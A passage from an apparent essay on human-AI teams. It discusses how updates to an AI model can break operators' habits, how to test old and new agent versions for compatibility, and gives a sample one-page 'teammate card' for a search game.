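A larger λ protects more of what people have learned, but may reduce accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to each user, because an error matters most to someone who often meets that kind of case. This improved the trade-off by about 13 per cent on average, though the gain varied widely between users.

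Compatibility matters only to people who know the old version, and a newcomer would do better with whichever version is easiest to learn. The basic compatibility score gives every case equal weight. If the old AI had been right about a few of the small circles, an update that got those wrong would lower the score, but it wouldn't harm a player who checks all the small circles anyway. For an operator, one new failure near a weapon could matter more than 20 elsewhere.

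Developers replace the language models behind many agents every few months, and an organisation that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it with such a penalty. The organisation can still test the old and new versions in the same situations before switching. For agents, the useful comparison is how often each version behaves as its operators expect, since many situations have no single right action.

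Random variation complicates this test. Suppose an agent behaves as expected in 90 per cent of runs in every situation. If testers ran the same version twice, it would behave as expected again in only about 90 per cent of the situations it handled as expected the first time. A compatibility score of 90 per cent for a new version would therefore not indicate a change, so testers need to compare the old version with itself first.

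After an update, experienced operators mainly need to know where their habits are now wrong. The algorithm that chose the traffic-light lessons selected the same kind of case, where people's existing habits would reduce their accuracy. A short note and a few practice runs on those cases should take less time than a full briefing, and the organisation can keep the old version in service until operators have completed them. It is unclear whether people unlearn a habit after reading a note. Some participants ignored their own correct rules about the AI, which is a reason not to rely on the note alone.

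### A one-page teammate card

The card below is for the search game's pilots. The version, accuracy figures, fog warning and untested conditions are invented. "Partial evidence" means experiments support something similar, but none has tested the entry alone with an AI teammate.

| Entry | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version and changes | Version 4, March. It now turns back after three hits, not five | Judgement, supported by the arithmetic of updates |
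| Rule and exceptions | It flies to the nearest unidentified site, even if you are about to reach it | Partial evidence: pilots asked for this, and a usable rule helped people operate a control panel |
| Relative strengths | Coastal sites: it gets 96% right, you get 76% | Partial evidence: Mozannar and colleagues cite a study in which showing the estimated confidence of both the person and the AI improved results, and their own lessons gave accuracy figures for both people and the AI |
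| When to check or take over | It often misses sites in fog | Partial evidence: lessons on where to rely on the AI helped with traffic lights but not exam questions |
| Capacity | It can't identify every weapon in four minutes | Judgement, based on what cautious pilots overlooked |
| Orders | It can look for sites, or for sites and weapons, but not for weapons alone | Judgement |
| Untested conditions | Night flights, or more than 60 sites | Judgement |
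| Learning | It won't learn your preferences as you play | Judgement, based on a common misconception |
| Things to practise | Leave it in Auto for a whole round, then fly its aircraft yourself | Partial evidence for trying Auto, judgement for swapping |

Mozannar and colleagues also put the AI's training data and overall accuracy on their card, which they regard as the minimum people should know. An operator can do little with either piece of information. Knowing that a traffic-light detector was trained on photographs of New York and the San Francisco Bay Area helps a driver only if they can work out where it might fail, so the card should name those places or conditions directly. Engineers and buyers can have a longer document.

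Before issuing the card, its writers could give it to a few operators and ask them what the agent would do in five situations, including some of the exceptions. If most operators miss the same question, the writers should first check whether the card's wording is at fault. In the search game, most readers missed the question about crowded quarters of the map.
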